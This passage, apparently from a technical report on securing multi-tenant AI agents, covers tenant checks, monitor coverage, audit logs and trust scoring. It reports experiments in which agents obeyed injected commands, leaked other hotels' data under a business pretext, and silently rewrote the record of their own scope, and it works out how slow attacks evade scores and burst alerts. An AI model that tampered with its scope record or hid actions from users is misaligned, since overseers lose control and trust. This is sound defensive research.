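The runtime has to look up who owns the record. Ndebugre's proxy does this for web applications by following foreign keys, which are database columns that point to rows in other tables. In the example, the invoice might point to a customer account that points to tenant 23. The runtime would compare this owner with the bound tenant, as it would if the model had written 23 in the call. Nothing in the ticket can change the owner, because the runtime reads the owner from the database, not from the request.

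On VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable test application, the proxy blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 harmless requests. The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. A wider test sent 1,732 harmless requests to three applications and produced no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.22% at 95% confidence for that kind of scripted traffic. A standard policy engine given the same ownership facts made equally good decisions, which suggests that the hard part is finding the owner rather than making the comparison.

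Checking ownership alone can still flag legitimate access, because owners share data. In synthetic databases with sharing and delegation, a rule that admitted only owners blocked 3 of 5 legitimate accesses. Ndebugre's revised rule, which also follows sharing relationships and abstains when it is unclear what they permit, blocked none of them. A tenant counter should likewise treat the read as harmless if tenant 23 is a parent company that shares its invoices with tenant 17, and record the call under a separate code such as `owner_unclear` if the sharing rules are unclear.

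The lookup may also find nothing. In one busy table of the hotel system, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant number. A runtime that uses another company's tools may not be able to query the database. It can try to learn ownership from past requests and responses, but *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) warns that traffic reveals only part of the information that authorization depends on.

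### Searches, free-form queries and joins

A search tool can return another tenant's document even when the call contains no tenant or record number, because it ranks documents by how well they match the query. Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured this in *Securing the Agent* with three invented tenants and 300 documents, using a framework that their employer, Red Hat, helps to develop. Without an access filter, between 98% and 100% of searches aimed at another tenant's documents returned at least one of them. With a filter based on the user's verified attributes, none did. The filter also stopped all 90 prompt injections in each set-up that used it, while 62% succeeded in one unfiltered set-up and 80% in the other.

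How often the filter removes another tenant's document is not a reliable count of attempts at cross-tenant access, because the search engine picks the documents and the model may have asked an innocent question. In a separate test with documents that were very similar across tenants, unfiltered search leaked another tenant's data in 52% of queries. A count of removed documents would therefore mostly reflect how similar the tenants' documents are.

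The timing of the tenant filter also matters. A system that fetches the best matches from all tenants and then discards the forbidden ones may have almost nothing left. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the share of relevant passages found among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 passages in the store to 0.2% with 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

Free-form database queries are even harder to check from their text. A query for the ten largest invoices names no tenant but reads every tenant's invoices. The condition `tenant_id <> 17` contains the correct tenant's number but selects all the others, and `tenant_id = 20 + 3` reaches tenant 23 without containing "23". *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), a paper on systems that turn questions into database queries, argues that the database should keep enforcing access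 rules deterministically, even though a model outside it writes the query.

A query can also name the correct tenant and still return another's data. Baig and colleagues give the example of a query that selects one hotel's reservations and joins them to a table of guests:

```
FROM reservations r
LEFT JOIN customer c ON c.id = r.customer_id
```

A filter on `reservations` doesn't restrict `customer`. The hotels share a guest registry, so a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. The most affected relationship in the audit crossed a tenant boundary in 15.72% of rows, and the inspected crossing records all contained a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so an operator can't assume that one measured rate applies elsewhere.

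For such a query the declared and bound tenants are the same, so the tenant counter stays at zero. An earlier version of the hotel system's audit log recorded only the first table, so the join did not appear there either. The current version makes developers declare each join, adds a tenant condition to the joined table and records both tables. Checking the owner of every returned row would reveal the crossings, but it would also keep raising alarms caused by the layout of the data.

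### Enforcing the boundary in the database

All these cases become safer if the database itself adds the tenant filter. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can do this through row-level security, which restricts the rows a query can return. MySQL lacks that feature, so Baig and colleagues designed a substitute with views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The application's account can read the filtered views but not the underlying tables, so a query that names an underlying table fails with error 1142.

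The production system uses a weaker arrangement because the views would have required changing the production database. All queries pass through one application module, which adds the filter and rejects raw SQL. A developer who forgets the filter gets an error. But the application's database account can still read every row, so code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's data. The team tested error 1142 only on a local copy.

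Database enforcement doesn't automatically keep the agent within the bound tenant. Baig and colleagues aim to confine reads to the user's entitlement, which they acknowledge may be wider than the one tenant intended for a session. If the support system worked this way, its database would allow reads from tenants 17, 23 and 31 throughout the session. To keep the agent out of tenant 23's data, the runtime would have to give the database only the value 17 instead of the full entitlement.

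A single value can also be faster to enforce. With the views, a test query took 186 milliseconds for one tenant and 1,549 for twenty. The production module took about one second for ten tenants and ten seconds for fifteen, because the database stopped using its tenant index, the sorted lookup that lets it find a tenant's rows quickly. Baig and colleagues attribute this to a missing combined index but couldn't test adding one because their copy of the database was read-only.

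If a reused database connection keeps the previous user's tenant setting, the next user's ordinary query may return the wrong tenant's rows. Opening a new connection for every request avoids this, but it added about 638 milliseconds per request on the network path measured.

A database filter that blocks access to another tenant's data often hides the attempt too. When the filter allows only tenant 17, a query for tenant 23 typically returns an empty result and no error. The agent may then tell the employee that tenant 23 has no invoices, and the operator's count of cross-tenant attempts stays at zero. To detect such attempts, the runtime still has to compare the tenant named in the call with the tenant the agent is allowed to access before it sends the query.

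### An experiment with three tool designs

Baig and colleagues compared three tool designs in 373 trials to test how design affects what an agent can reach. The agent acted for a user who was entitled to access three hotels but was working in only one. A separate server held the only database credentials.

| Design | Tool | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Validated argument | `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` | The server checks that the hotel is in the user's entitlement |
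| Validated argument with instruction | The same | The same check, plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data |
| No tenant argument | `get_reservations(limit)` | The server takes the hotel from the session |

They also used four types of request. The first was an ordinary task, as a control. In the second, the user asked for another hotel's figures on the plausible pretext of a business comparison. In the third, the user's message included a command that imitated a privileged system directive. The fourth hid an instruction in a guest note that the tool returned, like the paragraph in the support ticket. The researchers took the results from the server's log, not from the agents' own accounts.

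The eight model configurations behaved very differently under the business pretext. The first two results columns show the trials in which the tool returned the other hotel's data, and the last shows the trials with a visible attempt.

| Model | Validated argument | With instruction | No tenant argument, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not run | 8 of 13 |
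| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not run | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | Not run | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 24 of 56 |

With the validated argument, the server fulfilled every attempt because the user was entitled to access the other hotel. The 15 trials without a leak all came from the GPT-5.6 models, which didn't make the call. Several other agents raised authorization but supplied the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm their clearance in the same answer that contained the other hotel's figures.

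There were no leaks in 33 trials with the standing instruction, with an upper confidence limit of 10% on the leak rate. This suggests the instruction is effective, but only Claude's 18 trials provide evidence that it changed anything, because the GPT-5.6 models also declined without it. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, which complied most readily with the injected commands, were never given the instruction.

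When the tool had no tenant argument, the server accepted no call that named another hotel. In 12 of the 56 trials, however, the agent obtained another hotel's rows by altering or replacing the record of its own scope, a failure outside the tool's interface. The count of 24 visible attempts is probably too low. Some agents used the tool from a command line, where they could type a hotel number even though the tool didn't accept one. Others used MCP, where a well-formed call had no field for the number, so those trials recorded zero attempts whatever the model would have done. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini, which used the command line, made visible attempts in 21 of their 26 combined trials.

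The two injected commands produced a different pattern. These are the leaks with the validated argument and no standing instruction.

| Model | Imitation system directive | Instruction in a guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
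| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Claude resisted every injected command but complied with every business pretext, so its resistance to obvious attacks poorly predicted how it would handle an ordinary request. An operator that switched between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 might see its count of mismatches fall sharply while the number of attacks stayed the same.

Baig and colleagues also report no leaks from these commands in 108 trials of the other two designs, and conclude that the interface resists obvious injection. But all of those trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had refused the same commands even when the tool would have returned the data. Better evidence for removing the argument comes from the 24 business-pretext trials in which an agent visibly tried to access another hotel's data and the tool blocked it.

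### What a tenant counter would have recorded

The experiment didn't include a mismatch counter, so its implications for detection are inferred. In the validated-argument design, the entitlement check passed all 26 calls made under the business pretext, so an alarm based on that check would not have fired. An alarm that compared the hotel named in the call with the one the user was working in would have fired in all 26 trials, and in the 46 trials where an injected command succeeded.

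It would also have fired on an honest comparison. The business pretext is hard to distinguish from an honest comparison because the request came from the user, who was entitled to both hotels. The experiment counts the result as a leak because it assumes that the session covers only one hotel. No monitor can determine from the call whether a real manager had a good reason to ask.

The researchers ran the ordinary control task only three times, each time with Claude, which is far too few trials to estimate a false-alarm rate. In one trial, Claude tried to read outside the working hotel, which suggests that mismatches can occur without any pretext or attack.

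A mismatch is therefore better treated as a reason to ask the employee than as proof of an attack. The runtime could pause the call for tenant 23 and ask, in a dialog that the model can't answer, whether to add tenant 23 to the session. An employee who wanted to compare the two tenants could approve with one click, while one who had only asked for a summary of tenant 17's tickets would have good reason to say no. The runtime should count the mismatch and record the answer in either case.

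### Removing the tenant argument

Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant argument. If `read_invoice` takes its tenant from the session, the model can't specify tenant 23 in a call, even if it fully accepts the injected paragraph. Developers don't have to parse a tenant number, convert unusual digits or remember to add a comparison to each new tool. The protection also doesn't change when the operator switches to a more compliant model.

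But removing the tenant argument also removes the signal. A successful injection that would have produced a call for tenant 23, which the runtime could count, may instead produce a call for tenant 17's invoices or no call at all, and neither raises the count. A count of zero therefore no longer indicates whether anyone is attacking, as is also the case when software restricts the model to listed tool names.

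The experiment did not test a fourth design that would have made this trade-off clearer, in which the server keeps the argument but refuses any value other than the bound tenant. This design would have refused and counted all 26 calls under the business pretext. Removing the argument has a smaller advantage over this design, which is that safety no longer depends on every tool comparing the values correctly. An operator with a few well-tested tools might reasonably keep the argument to count these calls, but removing it is probably safer when there are dozens of tools written by different teams.

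The server can still detect some attempts after the removal. In the experiment, the MCP server refused a hotel number that a client sent even though the tool didn't advertise one. A server can count such unexpected arguments if the client's software lets the model write them. This count will miss attempts by models that strictly follow the tool's definition.

Users who work with several tenants still need a way to switch between them. Baig and colleagues propose a separate tool that lists the tenants the user is entitled to access, with the server checking the selection. If the model can make that selection, it can still choose tenant 23 after reading the ticket, so the runtime needs to count switches. If only the employee can make it, through a menu outside the conversation, the ticket's author has to persuade the employee as well as the model.

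## Calls the monitor does not see and records it cannot trust

Both of the support agent's counters could read zero while the agent was reading other tenants' data. The counters assume that every action passes through the monitored dispatch and binding points, and that the runtime's record of the identity and bound tenant is correct. Quadri's list of the assumptions behind KYA includes neither of these, covering only who holds the keys, how storage behaves and whether the cryptography is sound.

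### Which actions reach the monitor

Security engineers call the first assumption, that every call passes through the monitor, complete mediation. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) makes it an explicit condition of its design for a controller that approves agents' business actions. The design's guarantee excludes any action that bypasses the controller, such as a direct database edit.

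Some of an agent's tool calls go over HTTP to a remote tool server, and others go to a tool server running as a local process. The agent's runtime and the programs it starts can also write files or open network connections without any tool call.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measured how much of this activity different controls inspect. Its framework runs a fixed set of 15 actions, 7 of them tool calls, and collects the control's record of each decision. It then compares those records with what Tracee, a separate sensor, observed in the operating system's kernel. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, bypassed if it took effect without evaluation, and prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked it. The framework replays the actions without a language model, so every control is tested on the same ones.

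All the main experiments ran on a runtime called Pi. Some tested a gateway, a separate program that tool calls pass through on their way to the tool servers. Repeating the simplest gateway set-up on another runtime, OpenClaw, gave identical counts. Most of the gateway tests used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and one used the open-source agentgateway. The operating-system tests used a control called ActPlane.

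| Where the control sits | Tool calls over HTTP | Tool calls to local servers | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP calls | Checked | Bypassed | All bypassed |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | Checked | Bypassed | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with the same block | Checked | Checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Inside the runtime, with or without a gateway | Checked | Checked | All bypassed |
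| Operating system (ActPlane) | Bypassed | Bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

If the support agent's `search_tickets` ran on a local server and its `read_invoice` on a remote one, a gateway for HTTP calls would count mismatches for invoices but not for tickets. A check inside the runtime would cover both. KYA also runs inside the runtime, attached by hooks to the agent loop, with native versions for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a check placed there covers the calls that pass through the runtime's dispatcher but misses actions that start elsewhere. Quadri's evaluation of KYA doesn't measure this coverage.

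Adding a gateway to a check inside the runtime gave the control more information about each call but didn't cover any more actions. Adding ActPlane looks more useful. The runtime check and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions if their separate results add up, but nobody tested that combination.

ActPlane's low score on tool calls also shows that a control's position sets only an upper limit on its coverage. In theory, a control in the kernel can check 13 of the 15 kinds of route that Toyoda and colleagues identified, including every kind of call to a tool server, but it can't check a tool that works entirely in the runtime's own memory. ActPlane had no hooks for the tool calls in the test, so it missed all seven. The measured actions used only 4 of the 15 kinds of route, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs.

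A call also counts as "checked" when the control makes the wrong decision about it. A gateway that inspected every call but wrongly allowed `delete_account` would have perfect coverage by this measure.

### What to do about the uncovered routes

Operating-system monitoring alone doesn't extend the two counters. A kernel record may contain a file path or a network address, but it has no tool name to compare with the permitted list and no session to supply a bound tenant. The records also include activity from unrelated programs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that restores some of this context. While a tool runs, the monitor intercepts system calls, which are programs' requests to the kernel. If its standing rules don't cover a request, it asks an LLM whether the access is necessary and safe, given the task and the tool call that led to it. It caches the answers, so a count of the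 LLM's decisions would miss repeated requests.

A stricter approach is to make unmonitored routes useless. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, only the component that carries out approved actions holds the credentials for the business systems. If the support system worked this way, a program outside the monitored route couldn't read invoices because it would have no credential for the database.

The operating system can also block actions that don't pass through the monitor. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares this with adding a check to each tool, which leaves any forgotten tool unchecked. If the operating system blocks network access, a forgotten tool still cannot send an email. This block covers only effects that travel over the network, so tools that act through local files or shared memory need further restrictions.

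A blocked action may not be counted. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) warns that a sandbox, a restricted environment for running tools, doesn't necessarily log every event. In some of the configurations it studies, the runtime can also refuse a call before it reaches the sandbox. An operator who reads only the sandbox's log or only the runtime's log would miss the actions blocked by the other component.

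An agent may also be able to produce the same effect through several kinds of tool. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) tested whether a runtime's permission check gave consistent answers for five of them, including a built-in file tool, a shell command and an MCP tool. All ten decisions were correct. But the test called the permission check directly and never ran the actions, so it doesn't show that every live call reaches the check.

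Operators can check whether the monitor sees out-of-scope calls by adapting a method from *guardscope*. Before each measurement, the framework sends an action that the policy must refuse, and it starts measuring only after the refusal has been recorded and the record has arrived. An operator could send a harmless, labelled test call for an unlisted tool every hour through each route that the agent uses. If the count doesn't rise, a zero from that route isn't evidence that the agent made no out-of-scope calls there.

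The test should trace the event through to the dashboard. KYA sensibly keeps scoring and storing events when its connection to Prometheus fails, but the Prometheus counter can then fall behind the stored log. Comparing the two totals would reveal the gap.

### When the recorded tenant is wrong

Suppose the monitor receives every call, but the session record lists tenant 23 instead of tenant 17. A call for tenant 23 would match the record, so the mismatch counter would stay at zero. A legitimate call for tenant 17 would raise an alarm.

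In Baig and colleagues' comparison of three tool designs, 12 agents returned another tenant's rows after the writable record of their scope changed. The researchers' first detector checked where the record was stored and found 5 of the 12. In the other 7, the record was in its usual place but had different contents. A second detector checked the server's log of the scope in force at each call and found all 12.

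For the support agent, the runtime would need to compare the active tenant at every call with its own protected copy of the employee's choice. Checking only at the start of the session would miss a later change.

None of the agents mentioned the change in its answer to the user, so nobody reading the answers would have been alerted. Tests on a single model could also have missed the problem. Baig and colleagues ran Claude with the tool that takes no tenant argument, 15 times with general access to files and a command line and 15 times without, and it never tampered with the record. All 12 cases of tampering came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini.

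Baig and colleagues propose signed credentials as the remedy, because an agent can't change the scope in one without invalidating the signature. The deployed server refused all seven kinds of bad request they sent, including one with no credential, one with an expired or malformed credential, and one with a scope widened after signing. They didn't test whether the server accepts a valid credential, so a server that refused every request would also have passed. They also didn't repeat the agent experiment with signed credentials.

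The credentials in their design list everything the user is entitled to access, so a valid signature doesn't keep the support agent out of tenant 23. Keeping it out requires either a credential that names only tenant 17 or a session record outside the agent's reach.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a narrower kind of credential. The runtime issues a token before calling the model, never shows it to the model, and checks it against the file path in the model's tool call. A support system could do the same by checking a token for tenant 17 against the `tenant_id` argument.

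A signature also protects the tenant value only until the server copies it somewhere writable. Some databases can lock the copied value for the length of a connection, but Baig and colleagues point out that MySQL can't, so the application's account can change it at any time. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) sets a broader standard, that the agent must not be able to read, modify, select, forge or bypass the state a policy relies on. The ban on selecting means the model must not be allowed to choose between handles for different tenants.

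### When the log blames the wrong caller

In the tenant experiment, some calls arrived with the session record of a different trial, and the server logged each call under the trial named in that record. One Claude trial therefore appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction when another agent had made the call. The researchers used timestamps to find and exclude the misattributed entries, since each trial's real calls fell within a few minutes of each other.

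Any log keyed on the presented credential has this weakness, and Baig and colleagues think most production logs work this way. If one agent used another's credential to read tenant 23's invoices, the read would count against the credential's owner. An operator might then suspend the wrong agent and leave the real caller running. Checking the signature wouldn't help, because the credential is genuine.

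The log therefore needs evidence of the caller that doesn't come from the credential, such as the process that sent the call or the network connection it arrived on. If the credential belongs to the support agent but the connection belongs to the billing agent, the operator should investigate both agents before blaming either.

Naming can also split or merge event counts without any misuse. KYA can get information about an agent from both its registration and telemetry, and it converts the names to a common form because one agent could otherwise appear as two, with its events split between them. When one agent delegates work to another, the record should keep both identities, even if a scoring rule later attributes the event to the delegating agent.

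### What the record should contain

The attempt to read tenant 23's invoice would need at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The support agent, the employee, the session and the sending process | The credential may belong to somebody else |
| Verified tenant | 17, from the session record outside the agent's reach | A mismatch means little without a reliable reference |
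| Tool | `read_invoice` on the billing server | Two servers may offer tools with the same name |
| Arguments, or their hash | `tenant_id: 23` and the invoice number | They show what the agent requested |
| Decision | Refused, `mismatch_entitled` | It separates policy refusals from other failures |
| Outcome | Did not run | An allowed call may still fail |

Bhadane and colleagues would also record the version of every rule and fact behind the decision, so that an auditor can reproduce it after the rules change.

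Storing a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves keeps customer data out of the log, and an investigator can still confirm a suspected value by hashing it. But the hash doesn't show which tenant the agent named, so the runtime should store the tenant ID separately. Storing the arguments in full, as KYA does, makes an investigation easier, but the log then needs as much protection as the customer data.

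The log should include allowed calls as well as refused ones. Ten refusals mean something different among 20 calls than among 20,000. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy that records both kinds of call, along with the result from each layer of its policy.

Logs need separate fields for the gate's decision and the tool call's outcome. In one of Quadri's examples, KYA stores the gate's refusal as a tool result, so an analyst could mistake it for a tool that ran and failed. Another example uses an entry type called `governance_verdict`, which isn't among the seven types that the paper says KYA accepts.

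A tool call that returns an error may still have taken effect. In one of Yu's fault tests, a tool changed some data and then failed, and the change remained. If an interruption leaves a call without a result, Yu's runtime adds a placeholder, which completes the log but doesn't show whether the action took effect. The outcome field should therefore allow "unknown".

Counting distinct call identifiers can also miss calls. In Yu's tests, two calls with the same identifier produced two results, but this method would count only one call. The runtime should give each call a unique identifier and store the model provider's identifier in a separate field.

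Finally, somebody may alter the log after the event. KYA links its entries with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that requires a secret key *K* to compute. For entry *eᵢ*, the fingerprint is

*hᵢ* = *H*ₖ(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *eᵢ*),

where *H*ₖ is the hash function with key *K* and ‖ joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. If somebody without the key changes the tenant in an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. The chain can't correct an entry that was false from the start, so a wrong tenant or caller would remain in the log with a valid fingerprint.

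Anyone with the key can rewrite an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. KYA's threat model gives the operator the key and assumes the operator is honest, although Quadri claims in a worked example that not even the operator can rewrite the record. Quadri leaves to future work a version that no single party can forge. For now, an operator that needs to convince an outside auditor could send each new fingerprint to a separate organisation as soon as KYA computes it.

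## Turning counts into scores and alerts

A log entry records that the support agent requested `delete_account`, but the operator still has to decide whether to investigate. KYA summarises such entries with a score over the last 24 hours and a trust value that falls with each event and recovers over time. Quadri defines both, and they can rank two agents in opposite orders.

### The 24-hour score

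For each kind of event *s*, KYA takes the number of events in the window, *cₛ*, and a weight, *wₛ*:

score = min(50, Σ *wₛ* · log₂(1 + *cₛ*)).

The sum covers six kinds of event: out-of-scope attempts, calls that name another tenant, role refusals, blocks by the action gate, leaks of restricted data, and policy violations such as a successful jailbreak. The window is 24 hours by default, and the operator can change it.

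Because of the logarithm, each further event adds fewer points than the one before. The first out-of-scope attempt adds *w* points. Adding another *w* takes two more attempts, the next *w* takes four more, and the one after that takes eight. This keeps a very active agent from reaching the cap of 50 through volume alone.

The paper gives no values for these weights, and neither do the package pages for *veldt-kya* 0.1.0, the release of KYA that the paper describes, and the later 0.1.2. Quadri states that every weight is in the open-source code, so an operator who installs the package should be able to look them up. The following examples use assumed window weights.

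KYA adds the 24-hour score to a static score, which it calculates from the agent's definition, including its tools, the sensitivity of its data and the amount of human oversight. The total is capped at 100 and rated medium from 30, high from 60 and critical from 85. One of the paper's example agents checks documents for a bank and has a static score of 42. With an assumed weight of 6, seven out-of-scope attempts in a day would add 18 points and bring its total to 60, which is high. It would take about 143 attempts in a day to reach critical.

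Another agent at the same bank screens names against sanctions lists and has a static score of 34. The 24-hour score is capped at 50, so this agent's total can't exceed 84, one point short of critical. If the bank paged its staff (sent them an alert that interrupts their work) only for critical agents, it would never page anyone about this agent, or any other with a static score below 35, however badly it behaved.

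### Several kinds of event against one kind repeated

Quadri argues that the formula gives more weight to different kinds of violations than to repeats of the same kind. In the paper's example, an agent with one out-of-scope attempt and one leak of personal data is more suspicious than an agent with ten out-of-scope attempts.

Let *w*₁ be the weight of an out-of-scope attempt and *w*₂ the weight of a leak. The first agent scores *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the second scores *w*₁ · log₂ 11, or about 3.46*w*₁. The first agent scores higher only if *w*₂ is more than about 2.46 times *w*₁. With equal weights, one event of each kind scores the same as three out-of-scope attempts, and ten attempts score much higher. Whether the example is right depends on weights that the paper omits.

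There is good reason to give more weight to different kinds of events in a session than to repeats of one kind. If the operator forgot to put a necessary tool on the permitted list, the agent may repeat the same out-of-scope attempt all day, and the tenth attempt adds little evidence of an attack. A data leak in the same session would add much more.

But this reasoning holds only if the different kinds of signal come from different events. With equal weights, the single forbidden call in the loan example scores 3*w* because it set off three signals, as much as seven separate out-of-scope attempts under one label. A formula that gives variety a higher score should therefore count each call only once.

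### The trust value

KYA also keeps a trust value between 0 and 100 for each agent, human user and service account, with a separate value for each tenant. Every value starts at 50. Leaving recovery aside, the value after a series of events is

*T* = max(0, 50 − Σ *dₛcₛ*),

where *dₛ* is the number of points that an event of kind *s* costs and *cₛ* is now the number of such events since the start. An agent is "trusted" at 75 or above, "neutral" from 40, "risky" from 15 and "blocked" below 15.

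| Event | Points lost | Falls below 40 at | Falls below 15 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role refusal | 2 | 6th event | 18th event |
| Block by the action gate | 2 | 6th event | 18th event |
| Out-of-scope attempt | 3 | 4th event | 12th event |
| Data leak | 10 | 2nd event | 4th event |
| Cross-tenant attempt | 15 | 1st event | 3rd event |

Each out-of-scope attempt lowers the value by 3. The first leaves it at 47, and the fourth takes it from 41 to 38, which makes the agent risky. The value is 17 after the eleventh attempt and 14 after the twelfth. Each cross-tenant attempt lowers the value by 15, leaving it at 35 after the first, 20 after the second and 5 after the third.

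Repeated events keep their effect on the trust value, unlike in the 24-hour score. Ten out-of-scope attempts lower the trust value to 20, while one attempt and one data leak lower it only to 37. The trust value therefore ranks the agent with ten attempts as worse, the reverse of the paper's example. An investigator could start with a different agent depending on which score is charted, even though both are based on the same log.

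The debits also fit poorly with Quadri's description of the out-of-scope attempt as the strongest single signal. Only two of the five debits are smaller than the one for an out-of-scope attempt. The package page for *veldt-kya* also lists debits of 1 point for receiving an attack, 5 for a hallucination (here, an answer that the retrieved documents don't support) and 7 for a policy violation. An unsupported answer therefore reduces trust more than a request for a forbidden tool does, although the paper describes hallucination signals as weaker and more prone to false alarms.

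The debits could reflect potential harm rather than strength of evidence. Reading another customer's data is usually worse than a blocked tool call, so a debit five times as large might be reasonable. The paper doesn't give this explanation. It describes its scoring model as heuristic and notes that nobody has calibrated the factor weights against real incidents.

Giving one call several labels also distorts the trust value. If KYA deducted points for the forbidden call in the loan example as a role refusal, a policy violation and an out-of-scope attempt, the agent would lose 12 points and be classed as risky on the first attempt instead of the fourth.

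### Busy agents and honest mistakes

The trust value isn't adjusted for how many calls an agent makes. In *MCP-Bench*, 0.7% of o3's calls named an unavailable tool. At that rate, an agent would make its twelfth wrong call after about 1,700 calls. If it made 10,000 calls a day for a single tenant, it would be "blocked" in about four hours without any attack, unless its trust recovered quickly. A current model with three tools would probably take much longer to be blocked, but it would still lose trust faster on busy days.

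It takes even fewer false positives to block an agent when the events are cross-tenant. If the employee asks whether tenant 23 received the same refund as tenant 17, one legitimate `read_invoice` call lowers the agent's score from 50 to 35. Three such questions close together would make it "blocked".

An operator can't easily correct this by lowering the debits. KYA lets a tenant raise a weight above the platform's default but not set it lower, so that nobody can quietly weaken the monitoring. Only the platform's administrator can lower the default, and that affects every tenant. Each release also fixes the set of event kinds. An operator who wanted to deduct 1 point for an invented tool name and 10 for a real tool from another agent would have to modify the code or wait for a new version.

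Dividing the count of violations by the number of calls would avoid penalizing agents for being busy, but it would also make an attack easier to hide. One attempt to read tenant 23's invoices is 1% of 100 calls but 0.01% of 10,000, and the invoices are equally exposed in both cases. Rates are therefore useful for comparing models or releases, but a rare and dangerous event needs attention regardless of how many calls the agent made.

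### Recovery and the patient attacker

Trust has to recover, or every agent that works long enough will end up blocked. Quadri describes "time-decayed recovery" but gives no rate, and the package pages don't either.

Suppose that the gap between the trust value and 50 halves every *h* hours, and that an attacker causes one event, costing *d* points, every τ hours. Just after each event, the gap approaches

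*D* = *d* / (1 − 2^(−τ/*h*)).

The agent stays neutral as long as *D* is no more than 10. With a half-life of 24 hours, that requires about 12.4 hours between out-of-scope attempts. An attacker who kept to this pace could make about 700 attempts a year without the agent ever becoming "risky".

The 24-hour score wouldn't help much. At this pace the window holds one or two attempts, so the score never exceeds 1.58*w*. A 30-day window would hold about 58 attempts, but because of the logarithm they would give a score of only 5.9*w*. An investigator would learn more from the raw count of 58 than from either score.

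Cross-tenant attempts are harder to hide because each one drops the agent's score below 40, however long the attacker waits. With the same assumed recovery, one attempt every 19 hours would eventually change the agent's status to "blocked".

Changing the recovery rate doesn't solve the problem for out-of-scope attempts. An agent that makes 70 innocent mistakes a day stays neutral only if the gap halves about every 40 minutes. At that rate, an agent that never makes mistakes could make 70 malicious attempts a day and also stay neutral. The operator first has to separate innocent mistakes from malicious attempts, for example by checking whether the tool's name appeared in a ticket the model had read.

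An attacker can also spread attempts across tenants. KYA keeps a separate trust value for each tenant, so the same paragraph in ten tenants' tickets could produce ten attempts and leave each value at 47, which looks harmless. A daily company-wide count of `delete_account` attempts would show the pattern.

### Burst alerts

KYA handles sudden increases separately. It keeps recent events in Valkey, a fast in-memory data store, and sends an alert when the rate per minute exceeds the average of the past hour by a factor that the operator chooses. If *n*₁ is the number of events in the last minute, *n*₆₀ the number in the past hour and *k* the factor, the rule is

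*n*₁ > *k* · *n*₆₀ / 60.

A burst alert can flag an agent stuck in a loop of forbidden calls while the loop is still running. In Quadri, the alert is meant for live response and the stored log for later investigation.

When events are rare, this rule can raise an alert on a single attempt. With six out-of-scope attempts in the past hour, the average is 0.1 a minute. If *k* is 5, the threshold is 0.5, so the next attempt raises an alert. After an hour with no events, any attempt exceeds the threshold unless the software also requires a minimum number of attempts, which the paper doesn't mention.

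On a noisy counter, by contrast, the threshold can be too high to catch an attack. With 600 wrong tool names an hour, the average is 10 a minute and the threshold is 50, so an injected paragraph that causes six attempts to delete an account would go unnoticed. An attacker can also avoid an alert by raising the rate gradually, because each hour's attempts count toward the next hour's average.

Burst alerts and the trust value have different weaknesses. A loop of forbidden calls should trigger the burst rule within minutes, but one attempt every 12 hours can trigger it only if the counter otherwise records almost no events. An operator who relies on the burst rule therefore needs a separate count over weeks to catch slow attempts.

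### Charging the agent that delegated

In a system with several agents, an orchestrator passes parts of a job to sub-agents. Suppose the support agent is an orchestrator and sends invoice questions to a billing sub-agent. The billing sub-agent reads the injected paragraph and calls `delete_account`. KYA records the orchestrator's identifier in the event's `actor_agent_key` field and deducts the three points from the support agent.

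This is meant to stop an orchestrator from keeping a clean record when its sub-agents cause harm. Quadri had in mind an attack that *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang et al., 2025) describes, in which an attacker compromises an exposed agent at the edge of the system and uses it to influence agents closer to the centre. Quadri cites success rates of 40% to 78% against undefended systems.

Deducting points only from the orchestrator leaves the compromised sub-agent at its starting value of 50, even though the fault in this attack starts in the sub-agent. If several orchestrators use the same billing sub-agent, all of them may lose trust while the sub-agent's value stays the same. The paper's main rule has this effect, although its loan example deducts points from both agents. The argument for penalizing the orchestrator is that it chose to delegate and usually has more authority.

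Large teams also lose trust faster. An orchestrator with 12 sub-agents becomes "blocked" if each sub-agent makes just one out-of-scope attempt.

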